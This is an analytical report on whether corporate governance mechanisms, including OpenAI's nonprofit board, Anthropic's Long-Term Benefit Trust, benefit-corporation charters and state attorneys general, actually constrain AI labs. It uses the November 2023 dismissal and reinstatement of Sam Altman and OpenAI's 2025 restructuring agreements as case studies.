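# Do Nonprofit Boards, Benefit Charters, Safety Trusts and Open-Source Scrutiny Constrain AI Labs?

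## What would count as constraining an AI lab

AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the largest general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others. Most have investors who expect a return. Several have also put a body other than their shareholders above or alongside management, on the theory that people competing to sell a powerful and possibly dangerous technology should not be the only judges of when it is safe. OpenAI has a nonprofit above it, and a trust picks most of Anthropic's directors. Other labs publish safety policies, or release their models for anyone to inspect.

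A mechanism constrains a lab, in the strict sense used here, when the lab acts differently because of it. A formal power may or may not have that effect. For example, a committee could hold the right to stop product launches and not affect a single one in ten years.

### The legal forms

A board of directors is a small group that stands between a company's owners and its managers. It hires the chief executive and can usually dismiss them, approves the largest decisions and monitors risk, but mostly doesn't run the company day to day. Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, is a fairly typical large example. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which shareholders receive before their annual vote, all ten directors stand for election every year and can lose their seats with or without cause. Board committees handle audits, legal compliance and executive pay. The board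 opposed a shareholder proposal on the 2026 ballot about board oversight of AI, arguing that the full board is already responsible for AI risk.

Directors owe a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act for a stated beneficiary or purpose rather than for themselves. In an ordinary company they owe it to the company and its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe the duty to the charitable purpose, and the state's attorney general can enforce it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, stressed this difference while the deal was still being negotiated. It argued that OpenAI's nonprofit directors had an enforceable obligation to put the mission first and that the directors of the proposed new company would have no such obligation.

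A nonprofit can own a business. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, gives the example of *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, a for-profit newspaper that the nonprofit Lenfest Institute owns. Much of the appeal is that members of a charity's board cannot take a share of its earnings, so they have less reason to chase profit at the expense of its purpose.

Control of a company can be separate from ownership, however, as it is at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) held 26% of OpenAI Group (the business) when the restructuring closed in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Yet the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, through special voting rights unrelated to the size of its stake. The 26% is a financial stake, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI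 Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values, together with rights to further shares, at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Ebrahim takes the 26% to mean that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, which seems wrong as a description of the mechanism. Ebrahim's worry still has some force, because the holders of the other 74% can decline to fund the next round.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations* (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Directors have a lot of room in deciding how to balance these. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of the company's stock-market listing, sets out this duty. Anthropic's public purpose is to develop advanced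 AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic added a *purpose trust*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company and elect a majority of its board. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else has to enforce it.

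Safety frameworks and open weights are practices rather than legal forms. A *safety framework* is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. The lab writes the policy and can generally rewrite it. *Open weights* means releasing a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that outsiders can run, test and modify the model on their own machines. This gives outsiders a great deal of information but no say over what the lab does next.

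### Who controls each lab

Founders control most of the leading labs, usually through a dual-class share structure that gives their shares more votes than everyone else's. At Alphabet the ratio is ten to one. Outside shareholders dislike this structure but can do little about it. A resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* asks Meta's board to phase in one vote per share. Corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* reports that a proposal on the dual-class structure won 26.5% of the vote at Meta's 2026 meeting. That count includes the votes of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive whose control the proposal targeted.

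Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX now owns his AI lab, xAI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under SpaceX's *S-1/A*, one class of shares elects a majority of the board, so Musk chooses that majority for as long as he holds most of the class's votes.

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known for releasing open weights, reached much the same result by another route. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled nearly the entire company in May 2026, according to Lazarus (2026) in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*. Investors in the first outside funding round then had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year lock-up. Reuters, which could not verify these details, attributes them to the news site The Information in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*.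 Only a state AI investment fund was exempt. State money rose from 2% of the first round to 27% of the second, which totaled 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, which also draws on The Information.

The table shows the position as of December 2026, with the date of the latest figure where it is older.

| Lab | Who controls it | How | Source |
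|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Appoints and can replace all directors of OpenAI Group; 26% of equity (October 2025) | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, joined by the seven co-founders under the terms of the stock-market listing | Trust elects a majority of the board; a special share, due to be issued to the co-founders' company just before the offering completes, carries 50.1% of the general vote, which fills the other seats (terms filed October 2026) | Anthropic |
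| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Alphabet | 27.4% and 25.3% of Alphabet's votes (April 2026) | Alphabet |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | More than 61% of votes | PRI |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | 85.1% of SpaceX's votes (May 2026, before its listing) | Axios |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Near-total control (May 2026); most first-round investors have no votes | Lazarus, Reuters |

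Only OpenAI and Anthropic give a body without a founder's or investor's stake the power to choose most of the directors, and both arrangements have complications. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general announced that OpenAI's nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint and remove the business's directors. Not For Private Gain reads the final terms as giving the nonprofit the sole right to hire directors but a non-exclusive right to fire them, which would mean that someone else can remove them too. A stock market listing could also add to the pressure from shareholders. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 without settling on a date.

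### Five conditions

A board or similar body can stop an AI lab from doing something only if it has the authority to act, timely information, independence from the people it oversees, willingness to use its power, and the ability to remain in place after using it. Knowing who appoints the directors is therefore not enough to tell whether they can constrain the lab.

A hypothetical lab has finished a model that should earn $500 million in its first three months on sale. The chief executive wants to launch it on Monday, but the safety staff are worried by test results and have asked the board to delay the launch by three months while they investigate.

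Suppose the directors side with the safety staff, but the company's charter gives the chief executive the power to decide on launches. Threatening to dismiss him wouldn't work, because he holds most of the votes and would quickly replace them, so their resolution is only advice. SpaceX comes close to this. Only a vote of the share class that Musk controls can remove him, so he can lose his job only by voting against himself, as critics quoted in Fortune (2026) point out.

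Even a board with full authority cannot stop a release if the test results reach it after the model is on sale. If the lab released open weights, copies are already on thousands of computers and the board cannot recall them. The results can arrive late without anyone lying, because outside directors work part-time, meet every month or quarter, and know mostly what management shows them.

If the results arrive on Friday instead, the outcome depends on who the directors are. Three of the five might be executives, or hold shares that will rise on launch day. They might discuss the evidence and conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the risk is tolerable. OpenAI has faced a similar objection. When its new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, and Ebrahim finds it hard to see how they could oversee themselves. The OpenAI Foundation has since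 announced that it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, and that he will attend the business's board only as a non-voting observer.

Independent, well-informed directors with full authority can still decide to do nothing. They may reason, perhaps correctly, that a rival will release a similar model next month anyway, so a delay would cost $500 million and protect nobody. They may also want to avoid a conflict.

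Suppose the directors do order the three-month delay. Investors withhold their next payment, and half of the engineers threaten to leave for a competitor. Ten days later the directors have resigned and their successors approve the launch. Something similar happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and he returned within days. Directors who expect to be forced out for using their power will often be reluctant to use it.

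A board that meets all five conditions may review the evidence and rightly approve a model's release, so a launch on schedule does not prove that the board failed. Several bodies can also meet the conditions together. For example, an outside tester with no power over a lab may publish a result that prompts a regulator or a large customer to use its authority.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

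A chief executive who expects the board to refuse a launch will probably not propose it. He will add three months of testing to the schedule well in advance, and the minutes will record no disagreement. The minutes would look the same if he ignored the board completely. Counting vetoes is therefore close to useless, since a very strong board and a powerless one could both have none. Draft timetables and internal messages could distinguish the two by showing that a plan changed because somebody expected an objection. Such documents tend to surface only after a lawsuit or an angry departure, when the relationship has already broken down.

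Founders can shape both a lab's governance structure and its conduct, which makes the effect of the structure hard to isolate. Anthropic states in its registration filing that it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust itself. Founders willing to let outsiders elect most of their board were presumably already more cautious than average, so a cautious decision by Anthropic may be due entirely to them rather than to the trust. Comparing Anthropic with Meta means comparing founders at least as much as structures, and with six labs in the table, no statistical adjustment will separate the two. Better evidence comes from cases where the founders want one thing and the mechanism favours another, or where a single lab changes its structure and its conduct can be compared before and after. Even then, competition and the need for money rarely stay constant.

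Good intentions are also easy to state. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 51 who answered, those from the labs agreed most strongly, with an average of 1.54, against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Across all groups, 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment and let third parties audit their models. Perhaps people who care about safety go to work at labs, or perhaps lab staff agreed readily because a survey commits them to nothing. Either way, the results are weak evidence of what a lab will do when a delay is expensive.

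Most public information about these mechanisms comes from people with a stake in how they look. OpenAI describes its structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Board discussions are confidential, so a lab can announce a delay that makes it look good without disclosing a warning it overrode. Former employees and campaigners tend to publicise the failures. Outsiders are least likely to hear about cases where a director objected privately and succeeded.

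The strongest evidence is a decision that cost the lab money or delayed its work, that management opposed, and that people on both sides of the argument attribute to the mechanism. A delay that management was happy to make and that the lab credited to its own safety committee is much weaker evidence, even if the announcement is entirely true.

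## Dismissing the chief executive: OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive of the company they controlled. They had clear legal authority to do so, but most of management opposed them. Late on November 21, they agreed to reinstate him and give up most of their seats.

### The capped-profit structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, so it created a company, OpenAI LP, that could raise money from investors and give staff something like startup equity. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

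The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The operating agreement, quoted in Not For Private Gain, put the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

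A chief executive in conflict with the board of an ordinary company can ask the shareholders to replace the directors. Altman could not do this, because OpenAI's investors did not elect its board.

Microsoft did have other kinds of leverage. It had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, according to GeekWire, and supplied its computers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025).

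### Five days

The board had six members that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had been larger until several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever later testified that he had been waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

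De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) reported in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* that Altman joined a video call at noon on Friday, November 17, and found the directors waiting for him. OpenAI (2023) publicly announced that the board had dismissed him because he was not "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its oversight. The board gave no example and no vote tally. The four remaining directors were Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. If the decision required a majority of the full six-member board, all four had to support it.

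Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers also quit that day, including Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI.

Microsoft had no warning. By Saturday its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new company to house Altman and anyone who followed him, according to documents that California Insider describes. Late on Sunday Microsoft was still trying to get him reinstated, according to Fortune (2023). The board refused, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, which their colleagues could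 join.

The dismissal also threatened to cost employees a lot of money. They were about to sell some of their equity to outside investors at a valuation of $86 billion. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, called the deal "effectively dead on arrival". SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, put the equity of key employees at $10 million or more each.

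That Monday, employees circulated a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. VentureBeat counted 505 signatures early on. The total reached 738 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press (2023) obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

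Sutskever was one of the signatories. He had announced that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). The other three directors held out through Monday and seemed willing to test whether the staff meant it, while investors considered legal action.

The directors gave way on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive, at first without a board seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chaired the new board, alongside the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four previous directors to stay. No one had legally overruled the old board. According to California Insider, Altman later clarified in court that the outgoing directors fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors.

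Microsoft had some influence over the choice of new directors. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates, and AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026) reports that they vetoed at least two. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, formerly of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, formerly on Amazon's board, because of their ties to competitors. He called his input suggestions. By his account in GeekWire, Altman and other insiders had asked for his views, and the board was free to ignore them. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he proposed, later joined the board.

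### What came out later

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had acted quickly, without warning important partners or giving him a chance to respond. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, which is a reason for some caution about the findings, although Sutskever said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence.

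Much more came out through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he wrote for the three independent directors at their request. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

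Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever repeated what she told him about several colleagues without checking with them, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. One allegation concerned whether the new GPT-4 Turbo model needed to go through the DSB, an internal safety review board. Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through it, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He stood by his view of Altman, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

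The former directors testified more about how well the board was informed than about any particular product. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and was used to the board being poorly informed. McCauley had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports, and questioned whether the nonprofit was exercising any meaningful oversight of the business. Murati supported their accounts in recorded testimony, recalling that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

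When Musk's lawyer listed the four witnesses who had accused Altman of lying to or misleading them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not accept it, according to The Mendocino Voice. He also testified that the board had given him little justification at the time for dismissing him, Quartz (2026) reports. Nadella made the same complaint, called the episode "amateur city" and suggested that jealousy or miscommunication might explain it.

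The accounts also differ on safety. California Insider lists concerns about safety protocols among the directors' reasons, whereas WilmerHale ruled out product safety. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a director who cannot trust what the chief executive tells her about safety reviews has a safety concern even if she does not object to a specific model. But the board did not dismiss Altman to stop a release, so the episode does not directly test whether the board could have stopped one.

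There is a smaller discrepancy over how Sutskever prepared. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) says he collected evidence for the board for about a year. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removal wasn't feasible until the board's membership changed.

### Working backwards from the board's last choice

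The board dismissed Altman, Microsoft made its offer, the staff threatened to leave, and the board then had to hold out or give in. Game theorists usually solve such a sequence of decisions backwards from the last one, because a sensible person making an earlier decision would take the later ones into account.

Suppose the directors score each outcome by how well it serves the mission. A working OpenAI under a new chief executive scores 100, Altman's return scores R, and an OpenAI that has lost its staff scores E. If the chance of a mass exit is q, refusing to reinstate Altman has an expected score of 100(1 − q) + Eq. The directors should refuse only if that is more than R, which means q must be below (100 − R)/(100 − E).

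The table takes R to be 60. All the scores are invented.

| What happens if the staff leave | E | Hold out if the chance of a mass exit is below |
|---|---|---|
| They scatter across the industry and OpenAI closes | 50 | 80% |
| They resume the same work inside Microsoft | 20 | 50% |
| Another safety-minded lab takes over OpenAI | 70 | Any chance, even 100% |

During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. Her answer horrified many people, but it was a coherent position and a strong one for bargaining, because a threat to close the company would not sway directors who would rather see it close than take Altman back. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought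 the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no.

Microsoft's offer made her position much harder to hold. If they accepted, OpenAI's researchers would keep building the same technology, with plenty of computing power, at a company with no nonprofit overseeing it. Even a director who cared only about safety might prefer Altman's return to that. The offer also made the staff more likely to leave, because they now had somewhere to go together. Their letter cited Microsoft's assurance that it had positions for all of them.

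The board briefly looked for a better fallback. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday, Anthropic's leaders discussed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership. He was very unhappy about this, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised. OpenAI had already said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. But a merger would not have kept the staff from leaving, and OpenAI still relied on Microsoft for its computers.

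The staff's choice comes one step earlier. If an engineer with $10 million of equity stays and the board wins, the share sale probably collapses. She could instead move to Microsoft, whose chief technology officer publicly promised to match her pay, as Siegler recounts. But her best outcome is for Altman to return and the sale to go ahead, and signing the letter makes that more likely while committing her to very little. Once several hundred colleagues have signed, she also has to worry about being left behind in an empty company. This would help explain how the count went from 505 to 747 in a day. Because signing committed them to so little, some of the 747 would surely have stayed rather than resigned if the board had refused their demands.

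Microsoft too would probably have preferred not to carry out the threat. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's share included. The American Bazaar attributes the $25 billion estimate to Microsoft. The sum was roughly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI over several years, and reinstating Altman would protect that investment without the added expense. The directors could have reasoned that Nadella would hesitate to pay, but OpenAI would have collapsed if they were wrong.

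The evidence suggests that the directors did not foresee what followed. If they had, they would not have dismissed Altman in the way they did. Sutskever testified that he "had not expected" the employees "to feel strongly either way", and WilmerHale found that the board had not expected to destabilize the company.

Several changes could have made the dismissal hold. The directors could have waited for the share sale, which eventually closed in February 2024. Employees would then have had some cash, although most would still have owned plenty of equity. A contract barring Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff in bulk would have removed the obvious alternative employer. Speaking privately with Nadella beforehand might have done the same, if he had agreed to stay neutral. He thought a director should have contacted him, according to Courthouse News, though he might well have warned Altman.

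A successor whom the staff trusted would have helped most. Murati had supplied the evidence and was in charge for two days. If she had told the company on Friday afternoon what she later told the court, employees would have had to choose between two leaders they knew. Instead she was soon exchanging texts with Altman about how things were going. Fortune (2026) quotes one in which she wrote, "Sam this is very bad".

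### Did money or poor preparation defeat the board?

Fortune (2023) concluded "Looks like the money won" the day after the reinstatement. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* develops this into a general argument. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term *amoral drift* for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company, planning to raise its profits by, say, polluting more. Each small shareholder knows that her shares will not decide the outcome, so she sells even if she would prefer the company to stay clean. Managers who fear such a bid pollute more before one arrives.

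OpenAI had no scattered public shareholders, and its investors could not vote the board out. The Harvard Law Review argues that this structure protected the company from shareholders, when the greater threat came from its employees and suppliers. Startups can't afford to pay for scarce talent and computing entirely in cash, so they pay partly in equity. This turns employees and suppliers into "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as any shareholder and can also wreck the company by leaving. The review considers paying staff partly for meeting safety goals, but concedes that safety is hard to measure and that some harms will appear long after a typical three-year award has paid out.

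Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, also treat the problem as structural. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profit, then let what the paper calls self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter consider the resulting tension "potentially unmanageable".

Several facts fit the money explanation. The share sale was weeks or months away, its investors were pulling out, and some outside investors were considering writing their OpenAI equity down to zero. Employees could lose a lot of money by Christmas because of a decision nobody had explained to them.

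Other facts fit the financial explanation less well. Brockman and the three researchers quit on Friday, before Microsoft had promised anyone anything. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the letter only because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected less concern for safety. Sutskever led the case for dismissal even though his vested stake was worth about $4 billion by Lightcap's figures. He testified that losing the equity did not worry him that weekend and that he simply hadn't wanted OpenAI "to be destroyed". His account of his own motives may be unreliable, but if he had cared only about money, he would not have sought the dismissal in the first place.

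The alternative explanation is that this board did the job badly. Sutskever, who had reason to defend the decision, said that the process was rushed, that his fellow directors were inexperienced and that they had accepted poor legal advice. The directors had a long memo but apparently did not interview the people it named. They gave one sentence of explanation for replacing the chief executive and did not add to it when employees, Microsoft and Altman asked for more.

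Some of the secrecy was reasonable. If Altman had learned of the discussions before the vote, he could have lobbied against the directors or tried to remove one of them, and Sutskever had at one point told Altman that he supported Toner's departure. But this doesn't explain why the directors stayed silent after the vote, when they most needed the staff to believe them.

Better preparation would not have guaranteed that the board could remove Altman. He was still chief executive in May 2026, long after the press had reported most of the accusations against him. The staff may have known a good deal about his faults and still wanted him to run the company.

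On balance, the money at stake made the board's mistakes so damaging, but the board lost so quickly and completely because it was poorly prepared. One badly handled dismissal is far from enough evidence that money will always defeat such a board. A board with corroborated evidence, a willing successor and a completed share sale would have had a decent chance of removing Altman. Altman has said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure.

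Stopping a profitable release might be harder for a board than removing a chief executive. If directors accuse him of lying, they may be able to persuade his colleagues with evidence of what he did. But if they delay a product because of an uncertain risk, they would be asking the same employees to give up money when nobody has done anything wrong.

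## Enforcing a charity's purpose: the attorneys general, the courts and OpenAI's restructuring

The directors who gave way in November 2023 had no shareholders, but they were running a charity, and state attorneys general are responsible for holding charities to their purpose. A year later, OpenAI gave the attorneys general reason to intervene by announcing a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Those of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and negotiated over it for about a year. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to stop it in court.

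### Who can sue a charity

A charity serves the public, so it has no named beneficiaries who could sue its directors. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. If anyone could sue over that mission, the nonprofit would spend much of its time defending itself, often against competitors and cranks.

US states deal with this by having the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, represent the beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Local News Matters explains that two states have jurisdiction because OpenAI chartered its nonprofit in Delaware and has its headquarters in California.

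An attorney general may be short-staffed or reluctant to fight a large local employer. In *Holt* (1964), California's Supreme Court ruled that other people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, could also sue, partly because relying on one official was difficult in practice. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public.

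Donors are a harder case, since they have given their money away. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's lawsuit, reviewed the California precedents in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published on FindLaw. In one, from 2005, a foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA broke the terms. UCLA never hired anyone qualified, and the court rejected its argument that only the attorney general could sue. The current edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, also lists the donor who created a charitable trust among those who can enforce it.

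A ChatGPT user or an illustrator who has lost work to AI has no such connection. They can write to the attorney general, who may not act.

### From the December plan to the October agreements

OpenAI's management had wanted to reduce the nonprofit's control since at least February 2022. According to the order on FindLaw, Altman sent Microsoft restructuring plans that month, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The stated reason was "private benefit risk", presumably the legal risk a charity faces when its assets enrich private people.

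Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of OpenAI's planned conversion. OpenAI published the plan that December. Under the plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the business but have no more say over it than any other minority shareholder.

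Musk had already asked for an injunction to block the conversion until trial. His argument depended on whether his donations had created a charitable trust, which would legally bind OpenAI to the purpose he gave them for. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called that question a toss-up and denied the injunction. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes the request as "extraordinary and rarely granted". But she offered an early trial on the core claims, citing the public interest. If there was a trust, she wrote, the balance of equities "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Fortune (2025) took this as a strong hint that she would then be inclined to block the conversion. Musk's lawyer said he would accept the early trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit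 Entity*.

Most other opponents could not sue, so they appealed to the court and the two attorneys general. Twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Musk's case in April. That month, Not For Private Gain, whose organizers include former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and lawyers from two nonprofits, published an open letter urging the attorneys general to intervene.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI still intended to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and abolish the caps on investors' profits. A week later, Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again. Delaware hired independent counsel and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the new plan. In late October both states agreed not to object, and OpenAI completed the deal on October 28.

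### What OpenAI promised

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms most fully. In this contract, OpenAI makes a list of commitments and Attorney General Rob Bonta agrees not to object to the restructuring. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI cannot withdraw from the agreement alone, although a future attorney general could agree to end it. Bonta's promise also depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told his office. If important information turns out to be false or missing, the state may then be able to object.

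**Directors.** The Foundation's special voting rights come from its Class N shares. The memorandum describes its power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets two-thirds of shareholders remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. This probably explains why some accounts of the deal described the Foundation's right as exclusive and others did not. Other shareholders would struggle to use this power. If every share voted and the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be in favor. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

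A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, meaning they aren't employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets this test.

**Safety decisions.** On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". If a new model turned out to be unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and fixing this would take two months, the directors could not count the lost sales as a reason to release it now. When they decide whether to put advertising in ChatGPT, they have the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance several interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee also keeps its authority to halt a release.

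The rule has gaps. The memorandum does not define a safety issue, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could easily conflict with its mission. Directors could also justify considering revenue as a means to the mission. OpenAI must publish its charter and use it as its guiding principles, which include technical leadership. A director could sincerely argue that two months of lost revenue would leave OpenAI behind less careful rivals, and that this would be bad for humanity. The rule only forbids directors from caring about shareholders' money for its own sake, which is much narrower than it first appears.

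**Approvals and notice.** OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or most of its assets, or create new shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions. The Foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the mission or a material cut in its own Class N rights. The same notice requirement applies to moving either headquarters out of California. The notice period does not start until the notice includes all material facts, and the state can hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense.

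An attorney general who objected to a transaction during the notice period would have to negotiate or go to court, because the state has no veto. The three-week period is also much shorter than the year Delaware needed for the 2025 restructuring. The Foundation's board can even choose to give up all its Class N shares. That would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, but the memorandum does not list it explicitly.

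**Meetings and reports.** Members of a committee of the Foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year. Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet it every quarter. OpenAI Group must also publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission". The memorandum does not specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI Group could comply while omitting embarrassing information.

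A less noticed but potentially quite powerful term requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A determined Foundation could use this to build its own team of technical experts inside the company.

The memorandum also shows that California wanted to keep OpenAI in the state. Its opening clauses credit OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to California, and the first commitment it lists is to keep both headquarters there. Bonta was enforcing a charity's duty to humanity while trying to keep a large employer, and these aims could easily conflict.

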